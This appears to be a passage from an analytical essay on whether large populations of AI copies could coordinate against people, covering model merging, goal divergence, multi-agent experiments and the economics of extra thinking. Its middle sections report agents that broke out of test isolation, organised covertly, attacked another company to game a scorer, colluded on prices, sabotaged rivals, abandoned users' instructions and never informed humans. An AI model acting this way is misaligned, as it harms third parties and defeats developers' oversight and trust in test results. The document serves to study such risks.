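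Developers can instead train the experience into the weights. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves records of agents' work and repeatedly trains the model on them while the agents keep working. In their test on an adversarial task, this helped more with later situations and caused less forgetting than leaving the experience in context. The two methods can also support each other. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found signs that training can improve how agents use the experience they have kept.

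Training on new experience can damage old skills, though, so *Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots, recommends testing each new version on earlier tasks before releasing it. Training on everything a population of copies had written would also take about three times as much computing as writing it. Training on a tenth of the text would take only about 30 per cent as much computing as writing all of it, but someone would have to choose which tenth to use.

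Merging combines the weights of several specialised models directly, with no further training. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) gives the basic formula:

merged weights = W₀ + λ × (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_T)

W₀ is the original model, each ΔW is the change that one specialist's training made to it, T is the number of specialists, and λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. If λ is 1 ÷ T, the result is a plain average of the specialists' weights. According to *USA* (2026), merging works because models that start from the same weights tend to stay in a connected region where errors are low, so a model with weights between those of two specialists can still be good. Unlike sharing notes, merging therefore relies on the specialists having started from the same model.

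Suppose one weight starts at 1.0. Training in programming raises it to 1.4, and training in law lowers it to 0.8. The average of the two specialists is:

1.0 + ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.1

The merged model keeps a quarter of the change needed for programming and has moved in the opposite direction from the change needed for law. Researchers call this interference. Averaging a million copies would shrink a change that only one copy had learned to a millionth of its size. A larger λ would preserve more of that change, but would also strengthen any changes that conflicted with it.

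*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a merge as harmless if the result is about as good as the original model or better, which is a low standard for combining experts. Many methods try to reduce interference. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, 2025) compared six methods on four language models, with twelve specialised versions of each. Only the oldest and simplest method, which uses the formula above, reliably improved on the original model. *USA* cites a 2025 finding that the first few specialised models merged provide most of the benefit.

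Preparing the specialists beforehand may help. In *Learning Not To Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) adjusted each one to behave like the original model outside its own subject. For language models, this beat the best alternatives they tested by up to 2.9 per cent. That is useful, but far from enabling a million copies to combine what they learn each day into one model. With current methods, a large population would do better to share notes and train on a careful selection of its experience.

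### The same weights but different goals

Suppose 1,001 copies are building software for a hospital, and each wants the project to succeed. One notices that an hour spent tidying its code would save each of the others a minute, or nearly 17 hours in all. It does the work without payment, and nobody has to check on it.

Suppose each copy wants its own task to score well. The copies have identical weights and would describe their goal in the same words, but "my task" refers to a different task for each copy, so their goals can conflict. A copy would leave its code untidy because spending an hour cleaning it up would not raise its own score. It might also hide a mistake or blame another copy.

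Patel says that an AI firm would have no principal-agent problem, meaning that its workers wouldn't pursue interests of their own at the firm's expense. This holds for copies that care about the firm's success, but not for copies that care about their own scores. (He does expect the problem to get worse between the AI managers and the human shareholders, who would understand very little of what the firm was doing.)

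Which kind of goal an AI ends up with may depend on how its developers reward it. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a post on an AI safety forum, distinguishes having the same weights from sharing a reward. Two copies of a model, or two different companies' models, could work on different parts of a mathematics problem and receive a reward for their combined answer. Copies could also have separate rewards, for example if one model played the red, blue and green players in a game and its developers rewarded each colour only for its own success. In ordinary training on single tasks, the reward in one session depends on what happens in that session, so a copy has no direct incentive to help a copy in another.

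An AI trained this way might therefore care only about its own session. But training doesn't necessarily make an AI want the reward itself. Alex Meinke suggested in a forum comment that earlier training on ordinary text might favour goals about the real world over goals about the AI's own session. This suggestion isn't evidence about what happens in a very capable model. Cotra's account doesn't settle the question either, because an AI that seeks its supervisors' approval might seek it only for the copy that is running.

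Copies that care only about their own scores could still join a revolt if each expected a better score afterwards. But they would have to agree on who got what, and a copy whose session ended before the victory would have nothing to gain. Even a small conflict of interest can badly damage cooperation. For example, two copies might each choose how many hours, from 2 to 100, to put into a joint job. Both would earn one point for each hour in the lower of the two choices. If their choices differed, the copy that chose fewer hours would also gain two points and the other would lose two.

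If both choose 100 hours, each gets 100 points. But either could get 101 by choosing 99. The other would then do better with 98, and the same reasoning leads them down to 2 hours and 2 points each. They could lose 98 per cent of the 100 points each might have had, even though their interests are almost the same.

Copies with the same underlying goals can also receive conflicting instructions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of one model sabotaged one another's work after each received a different version of the same job. Memory can also divide copies, since one that has negotiated for a company for a month will have notes full of that company's interests. Training can divide them too. If some copies write code and others look for faults in it, and the model can tell which role it has, it may learn separate habits for each. Developers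 therefore have some control over how united their copies are.

### Guessing what another copy will do

A copy that loses contact with another copy can predict what the other will do by asking what it would do itself, or by starting a new copy and watching it, while a person has to guess what a colleague will do. Suppose two copies must each choose one of 100 servers to search for the other. If they choose at random, they will meet 1 per cent of the time. If the model has a favourite that it picks 60 per cent of the time, both will pick it 36 per cent of the time. The post on sameness suggests that similar internal concepts could also help copies agree on a signal without discussing it, or hide messages in ordinary text.

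Being able to predict each other might help even copies with selfish goals. In the game about hours, each could reason that the other will make the same choice, so both should choose 100. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither choice causes the other. Real copies also don't always cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all betrayed one another at the same time.

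A copy also needs to know another copy's situation to predict it well. If one copy has just read a message showing that people have discovered the plan, a copy that hasn't seen the message will still expect it to follow the plan. Whoever holds the weights can predict copies in the same way. The developer, for example, can put a copy in a staged version of the situation and watch what it does, although a capable model might recognise the test.

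### What carries over from emulated people

Shulman argues that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An operator could thoroughly test a saved emulation's loyalty, then run any number of copies from it. The copies would agree to be deleted after a short time, before their values could change. In a crowded labour market with low wages, even a modest gain in productivity would let such a group outbid emulations that wanted to survive as individuals.

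A superorganism could also accept terrible losses. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Individuals who cared about their own survival would refuse to launch it, but a superorganism could treat the losses as ordinary deletion and replace its members as it built new hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson has described a more divided society of emulations. Most are copies of about a thousand very able people, and he calls each person's copies a clan. A clan is legally responsible for its members, so it polices them to protect its reputation. Members often split off a copy to do a few hours' work and then end. They see this less as dying than as choosing not to remember an afternoon. But the clans also compete, and Hanson expects employers to avoid depending too much on any one clan, since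 its members might favour one another over better candidates. In his account, most humans live comfortably on their investments.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. Strong loyalty usually works in small groups, and detecting changes in values in a large one could be expensive. He thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of a superorganism at lower cost. He also doubts that specialised copies could merge back into one mind, and experiments on merging language models so far support him. But he accepts that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

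Hanson's point about contracts is stronger for business than for a revolt. Two firms can sue each other, but conspirators can't ask a court to enforce a secret agreement to overthrow the government. Shulman similarly says that superorganisms could coordinate where legal methods are unavailable. So shared goals may add only a little to an AI company's profits but be essential to a takeover.

Some of this depends on the copies being emulated people. Language models don't get tired or bored as human workers do, so there is less to gain from saving a copy's state when it is working at its best. Shulman also has to explain why a person would consent to deletion, and cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that someone destroyed and exactly rebuilt elsewhere would survive. A language model needn't hold any view about survival, because its aims come from training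 rather than from a human life. For the same reason, nobody can get a loyal model by choosing a person with a long record of loyalty.

Shulman applied the argument about easy copying and competition to intelligent software in general, not only emulations, in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Language models already normally start each job from the same saved state, since every new session begins with the same weights. This limits how far the copies' aims can drift apart, but it also discards whatever they learned in earlier sessions. In a plot that took months, each copy would have to leave notes for the next, and people who found those notes could read or change them.

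## What have groups of AI agents done when they could cooperate?

We can't tell from theories about shared weights and goals whether copies will work together in practice, but AI developers now run groups of agents large enough to observe. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which copies of its models could communicate. The same month, investigators reported that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work alone had found one another and organised themselves, and that many of them had attacked another company.

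### Dividing up the work

In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. A group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while independent copies of the same model, each searching a different part of the code, found 21.

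Much of this difference comes from the group using more tokens and searching more code, rather than from cooperation. The group used 27 million tokens, while the independent copies used 6.5 million. The group could also search anywhere, while the independent copies had to stay in the core code of each project. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core, which leaves about 133 inside it.

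Group: 27 million ÷ 133 ≈ 200,000 tokens per flaw

Independent copies: 6.5 million ÷ 21 ≈ 310,000 tokens per flaw

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure. The group may have done a little better than the figures suggest, since it used some of its tokens to search outside the core, but 21 flaws are too few for a precise comparison. The group missed nine of the 21, despite using four times as many tokens.

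Still, the agents in the group built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated searching in future. Each agent's ability matters too. A similar group running the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Searching for flaws is easy to divide because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also tested groups of 10 to 80 agents on a job that is harder to divide, giving them 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Some groups had to form their own teams, some received a list of teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive. The choice of arrangement made little difference, which is some evidence against Patel's idea of a firm run by copies of an AI chief executive. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a speed that didn't suit human players.

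As groups grew, a smaller share of their work ended up in the game. The drop was steepest for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the program and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they abandoned many that conflicted with one another. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Adding copies of the older models therefore wasted a lot of work, but newer models may waste much less.

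Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had seen favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and these showed which option was better. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, but groups of other models were right in only 17 to 36 per cent, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

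Human groups make the same mistake, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The mistake could be serious in a takeover attempt, where one copy might be the only one to notice that a guard had changed his routine or that a password had expired.

### Making the same mistake

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their working version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Such shared preferences could help copies find each other when they can't communicate.

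But this predictability is a problem when copies need to try different things. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system all tried to get their jobs done by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

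The same tendency can help copies cooperate against somebody else. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't talk, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. So copies can act together at other people's expense without a shared goal, although they don't always cooperate, as shown by the agents that all betrayed one another in Anthropic's repeated game.

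Agents can also share a mistake by believing one another, even if they are different models. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents from several developers work together in public. The agents built a website to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. One charity sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded it as evidence that their website was useful, and the claim grew as they repeated it. Eventually they told people that the charity was using the website to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

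On another occasion, the agents spent a day searching for a document that one or more of them had invented. When people told the agents it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them. The AI Village isn't a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often such things happen. But it suggests that mixing different models wouldn't be enough to prevent correlated failure.

Newer models seem better at spotting unreliable information. Anthropic tested agents that relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

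If copies of a model fail in the same ways, that could hurt either side in a conflict. People who fooled one copy with a false message might fool thousands with the same message. But if people relied on copies of a single model to guard their computers, an attacker that fooled one copy could probably fool the others.

### Fights and truces

In the experiment where copies sabotaged one another, Anthropic had designed the job to cause trouble. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and each started without information about the other two. Over the next four hours, the copies repeatedly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own work as a rival's.

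Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and the outcome depended on the model. Mythos 5 copies reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy forcing the others out or never ended. Mythos copies often locked out their rivals before making peace, so the more capable models weren't simply more peaceful.

In many of the truces, copies apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they arranged a contest to see which programming language performed best. The copy working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

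This is a small version of a problem in Karnofsky's first scenario, where copies working for different owners have to end up on the same side. The Mythos 5 copies reached agreement, usually within two hours, and sometimes by dropping what their users had asked for. But they were only arguing about a programming language, so the result doesn't show that they would desert their owners over anything important.

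### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent in the test gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

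Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the flaws can't be used in the way the test requires. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could read it. Others began posting there too, and three hours later this message board held 1,188 messages from 53 agents.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attacking agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

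The 1,200 agents were only a few per cent of those OpenAI had started. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

The group soon had something like managers. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and far more computing budget left. The founder sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

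The agents also developed rules for working together. They could ask others to wait, claim responsibility for a shared resource or veto a plan. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped replying, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, another case of copies having the same idea. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began adding digital signatures so others could check who had written a message.

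Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, by carrying out experiments that might end their own run and whose results only other agents could use. The leading agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them to volunteer. Many volunteers already expected to fail, so they had less to lose. One agent invented a risky kind of experiment that others then tried, but when its own turn came, it decided the danger to its task was too great. METR didn't notice any agents free-riding, and few asked for anything in return for their help.

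Much of this coordination was clumsy. The leading agent remarked that too many efforts were duplicated. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with a very long time. But METR says it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

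Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Although the group was organised, it ran on computers it didn't control. METR doesn't know why the agents stopped, but thinks something outside the group probably shut them down. The attack quickly lost momentum, partly because it hadn't produced anything useful, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

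Yet shutting down those agents didn't end the cooperation. A later set of agents found the message board and adopted the earlier group's system of signatures. OpenAI had erased a previous message board on 6 July, without realising how important it was, and agents had started another within about a day of the tests resuming. Anyone trying to stop such a group would have to deal with the records its members leave behind as well as the agents themselves.

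### What the agents wanted

The agents wanted to pass their test. METR used AI to examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one motive, and METR found the following motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
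| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but they fit the rest of its account and the view of Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

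The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to get the answers the test required. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained those answers. They spent days looking for a way around this check, and many hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of their work improved their scores.

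In this correlated failure, hundreds of agents acted on a reasonable belief without finding out that it was wrong, so having more agents only meant more work on a problem that didn't exist. In a takeover attempt, a similar mistake about what the defenders could see might waste months or lead every copy into the same trap.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher asking for access to their data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

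### How much the investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, so they could read only a small part themselves. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages.

These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. METR also found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, which could have made the group look better organised or less deceptive than it was. One of the analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have detected a lie. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records. The falsifications that METR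 found were obvious tests.

OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted there. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. One of them, Cotra, has predicted that AI could become hostile, so she might be expected to take such an incident seriously. But OpenAI's own report describes the same main events, including the message board, the division of labour and the attack. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than any judgement about how skilfully the agents worked together.

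### Other explanations

Nobody told the agents to cooperate with agents on other tasks, but OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication developed from this. The research model was also in training at a time when agents had already found ways to exchange messages. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. If messages helped agents score well, the training would have rewarded sending them.

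The incident is therefore weak evidence that copies cooperate simply because they have the same weights, but better evidence that training for teamwork can lead agents to cooperate when developers don't want them to. That isn't reassuring, because companies want agents that can work in teams and will probably keep training them to do so. These agents also helped one another with quite different tasks, which makes it less comforting that, in theory, a copy rewarded only for its own task has no direct reason to help the others. They may have helped partly because a general way of passing the test would have benefited them all.

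Others blame careless security. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar argues that the underlying cause was a lack of basic engineering. He says OpenAI had given the agents a permissive set-up, and that ordinary monitoring of network traffic should have raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity in late May. In late June, staff responding to a security alert linked it to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym test, but were advised that they didn't need to stop the test.

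Careless security explains how the agents were able to reach one another and Hugging Face, but not why they shared discoveries, accepted assignments and took risks for other agents once they could. Better security might therefore prevent a repeat without making the models any less inclined to cooperate. Because the security was careless, the attack is also weak evidence of how such a group would do against a well-defended target. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf similarly says that an attacker's ability can only be judged relative to the security it faces, according to an essay that the writer Venkatesh Rao wrote partly with AI.

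Rao worries that human-like language misleads everyone involved. Patel had described the incident as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", and the neuroscientist Anil Seth criticised him for treating the agents too much like people. Rao accepts that some comparisons are useful. An agent that uses the last of its budget on an experiment for others is making something like a sacrifice. But "sacrifice" also suggests loyalty and a fear of death, for which there is no evidence. He points out that imitation, a general tendency to be helpful, or habits of teamwork learned in training could all produce the same behaviour.

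These objections are good reasons to doubt claims about what the agents felt, but they matter less for Karnofsky's argument, which depends on copies acting together, whether or not they feel loyal. Rao himself concludes that the agents planned for themselves and, to a significant degree, organised themselves, but that nobody has shown them inventing an independent final goal.

### Could such a group plot against people?

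Plotters have to find one another, agree on a plan and keep it secret. The July agents found one another and formed a group within hours, with no prior arrangement, and did so again after OpenAI had erased an earlier message board.

The agents were less good at agreeing, and they sometimes gave surprising weight to each other's orders. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent had stopped because it recognised that running its code on Hugging Face's computers would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and according to Rao, the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Following orders this readily made the group quick to act but also easy to mislead. For most of the incident, anyone who could write on the board could have posted an order under another agent's name.

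The agents seldom tried to hide from people, so it is hard to judge how well they could keep a secret. They worked much harder at fooling the automatic scoring program. In early July, before the attack, agents used a shared system so heavily that it crashed, which led OpenAI to investigate. A group trying to stay hidden would need to attract much less attention, which may be difficult for copies that all send requests at once. Even so, OpenAI took until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents, to notice the suspicious activity that led it to uncover the attack.

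None of the agents told a person what was happening. When METR searched all its records, it found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. A human conspiracy of 1,200 people would probably include someone willing to inform on the rest. Anyone relying on some copies to report others' misbehaviour would need to train them to report it and give them an obvious way to do so.

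The July incident makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more plausible than when he wrote. More than a thousand copies cooperated without any person telling them to, and hundreds of them knowingly broke into another company's computers. But their shared problem was a test that many of them couldn't pass honestly. Neither the incident nor Anthropic's experiments produced the common purpose that copies would need to overpower humanity, one that lasts from one job to the next and outweighs the instructions of their different owners.

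## How far does more thinking turn into economic and military power?

A hundred million AI copies that cooperated perfectly would still produce only the results of thinking, such as plans, designs, programs and messages. These are worth far more to a project that lacks good ideas than to one that lacks steel. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence would help with a particular task, and how soon. He expects the answer to depend on the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic for anyone to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

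One of these limits, human constraints, would restrict a hostile AI less than an AI doing the beneficial work that Amodei's essay describes. Many of these constraints are laws and safety rules, such as the requirement to test a drug before selling it. An AI trying to overthrow people wouldn't follow these rules, although it would have to hide that it was breaking them.

### Thinking and everything else

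Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose output depends equally on thinking and on physical inputs such as machines, energy, materials and manual work, and count today's amount of each as 1. A standard formula for output is then:

output = (½ × thinking^r + ½ × physical^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Now let thinking rise 100-fold while the physical inputs stay the same. If thinking can fully replace them, r is 1 and output rises to ½ × 100 + ½, or about 50 times its old level. Economists call the middle case, in which σ is 1, Cobb-Douglas. The formula then becomes the square root of thinking times physical inputs, so output rises 10-fold. If the two are hard to substitute, with σ at 0.5, r is −1:

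1 ÷ (½ ÷ 100 + ½) ≈ 1.98

Output less than doubles. Even unlimited thinking couldn't push it past double, because the ½ that stands for the physical inputs never shrinks.

| Thinking multiplied by | Output, perfect substitutes | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |

The top row roughly represents what the first large population of copies would be. By caseymilkweed's figures, 80 million digital workers would equal about 10 per cent of the world's knowledge workers. Adding that many raises output by about 5 per cent in all three cases, so it hardly matters which case is right. The cases differ widely only when copies greatly outnumber human knowledge workers.

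The same formula bears on whether copies could earn enough to pay for more copies, as Karnofsky expects. In a competitive market, pay tends towards the value of what one more worker would add. With an elasticity of 0.5, that value falls by only about 9 per cent when thinking rises by a tenth, so the first 80 million copies could earn nearly professional wages. When thinking rises 100-fold, the value falls by more than 99.9 per cent. All thinkers, human and AI, would then together earn about 4 per cent of what thinkers earned before, and nearly all income would go to the owners of machines and materials. In the Cobb-Douglas case, each thinker's pay falls to a tenth, but thinkers as a group earn ten times as much. It is therefore plausible that copies could at first sell their work and buy more hardware, as Karnofsky expects, but much less certain that they could keep doing so as their numbers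 grow.

These figures hold physical inputs fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but not for a decade. Copies could design better machines, and investors would pay for more of whatever had become scarce. Amodei expects intelligence to run into bottlenecks at first and gradually find ways around most of them. History suggests this can be slow. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the American economy's main source of power until 1920. The magazine forecast that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably closer to 3. If AI added 9 points to ordinary growth of 3 per cent, the economy would double in about six years, which would be extraordinary but much slower than the population explosion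 in Karnofsky's essay.

### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already does much of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active a year earlier. With every kind of tool they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases.

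Demirer and colleagues explain this by treating software as a chain of stages, where the output of each stage needs more work before the next can use it. People have to check the code, combine it with other people's and decide when the product is ready. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that must follow it. If both mattered equally at some stage and human effort stayed the same, that stage's output could rise by at most a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 26 per cent, however much code arrived from the stage before.

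But checking code is also thinking, and a human-level AI could do it. The fall from 17 times the code to 1.3 times the releases happened when AI did part of the job and people did the rest, so it is weaker evidence about copies that could do every stage. Their data on app use is more relevant to such copies. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces they examined and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find and try them, in which case better programmers wouldn't have helped much.

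A company's staff can also remove a bottleneck by deciding to trust AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to check. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, kept growing with practice, and was close to double in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the developers didn't have to undo or repair changes more often than before.

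The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see. Staff also knew that management was counting pull requests. Still, the result suggests that human review will limit AI's output only as long as people insist on reviewing it. Reviewers are also among the few people who could notice hostile code, and at this company they had started approving code with little scrutiny.

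### A hundred times as many researchers

Research might seem to be the area where extra minds help most, but researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's discoveries. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. If the power is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast:

100^0.5 = 10

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a power of 0.75, which gives about 30 times. They also estimate that the world has roughly ten million working researchers. Today's chips could plausibly support tens of millions of digital workers. If 20 million of them worked as researchers and were as good as the human ones, the number of researchers would triple, and research would go roughly 1.7 times as fast with a power of 0.5, or 2.3 times as fast with 0.75. That would be a large gain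 for science, but it wouldn't obviously let anyone overpower the world.

Copies might suffer less from this apparent duplication of research than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that about half of it comes from a fall in average ability, since the best people go into research first. That wouldn't happen with copies, which would all be equally able. But Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents showed that copies tend to have the same ideas, so they might duplicate one another's work more often than people do.

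Discoveries also get harder to make as the easy ones run out. According to one estimate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. Even after allowing for both effects, they expect AI to bring a century of technological progress within a decade, which they calculate would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort over the ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it first matches humanity's, so it is about ten million times as large by the end of the decade. More than half of that growth rate comes from better algorithms, but the chips for running AI also double each year, which alone would give a 1,000-fold increase.

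The argument's weak point is the assumption that thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments would slow progress but think their conclusion still holds, because thousands of researchers could design each experiment to yield as much information as possible, simulations could replace some experiments, and fields such as mathematics need hardly any. A footnote in their paper considers a less favourable assumption from the economist Phil Trammell: copies do the easily divided work first, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress. Ten million times the effort would then raise technological growth from about 1.5 per cent a year to 20 per cent. That is just over the tenfold speed-up they need, but only because the calculation ignores the fact that ideas get harder to find, and they concede that the case no longer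 seems clear.

They also argue that slow fields don't matter much because overall progress is an average. A century of advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for no progress in medicine. This is a fair reply if the question is how fast technology as a whole will change. It applies less to an AI that needs a particular thing, such as a power supply that people can't cut, because advances in mathematics wouldn't provide one.

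### Can AI research feed itself?

AI research might be an exception. If AIs doing research make AI better, and better AI does more research, progress could keep speeding up with no extra people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a self-sustaining acceleration and try to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be to produce it.

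They measure ability in points on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In the available data, developers' research inputs roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency also roughly tripled, meaning that training a model to a given level took about a third as much computing each year. They therefore assume that 15 per cent more research effort eventually yields 15 per cent more efficiency. Other data suggest that this gain is worth about one point on the index. So if each new point makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive, that is enough to produce the next point, and progress sustains itself.

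The actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model 16 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was too small to establish. In a survey since then, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive.

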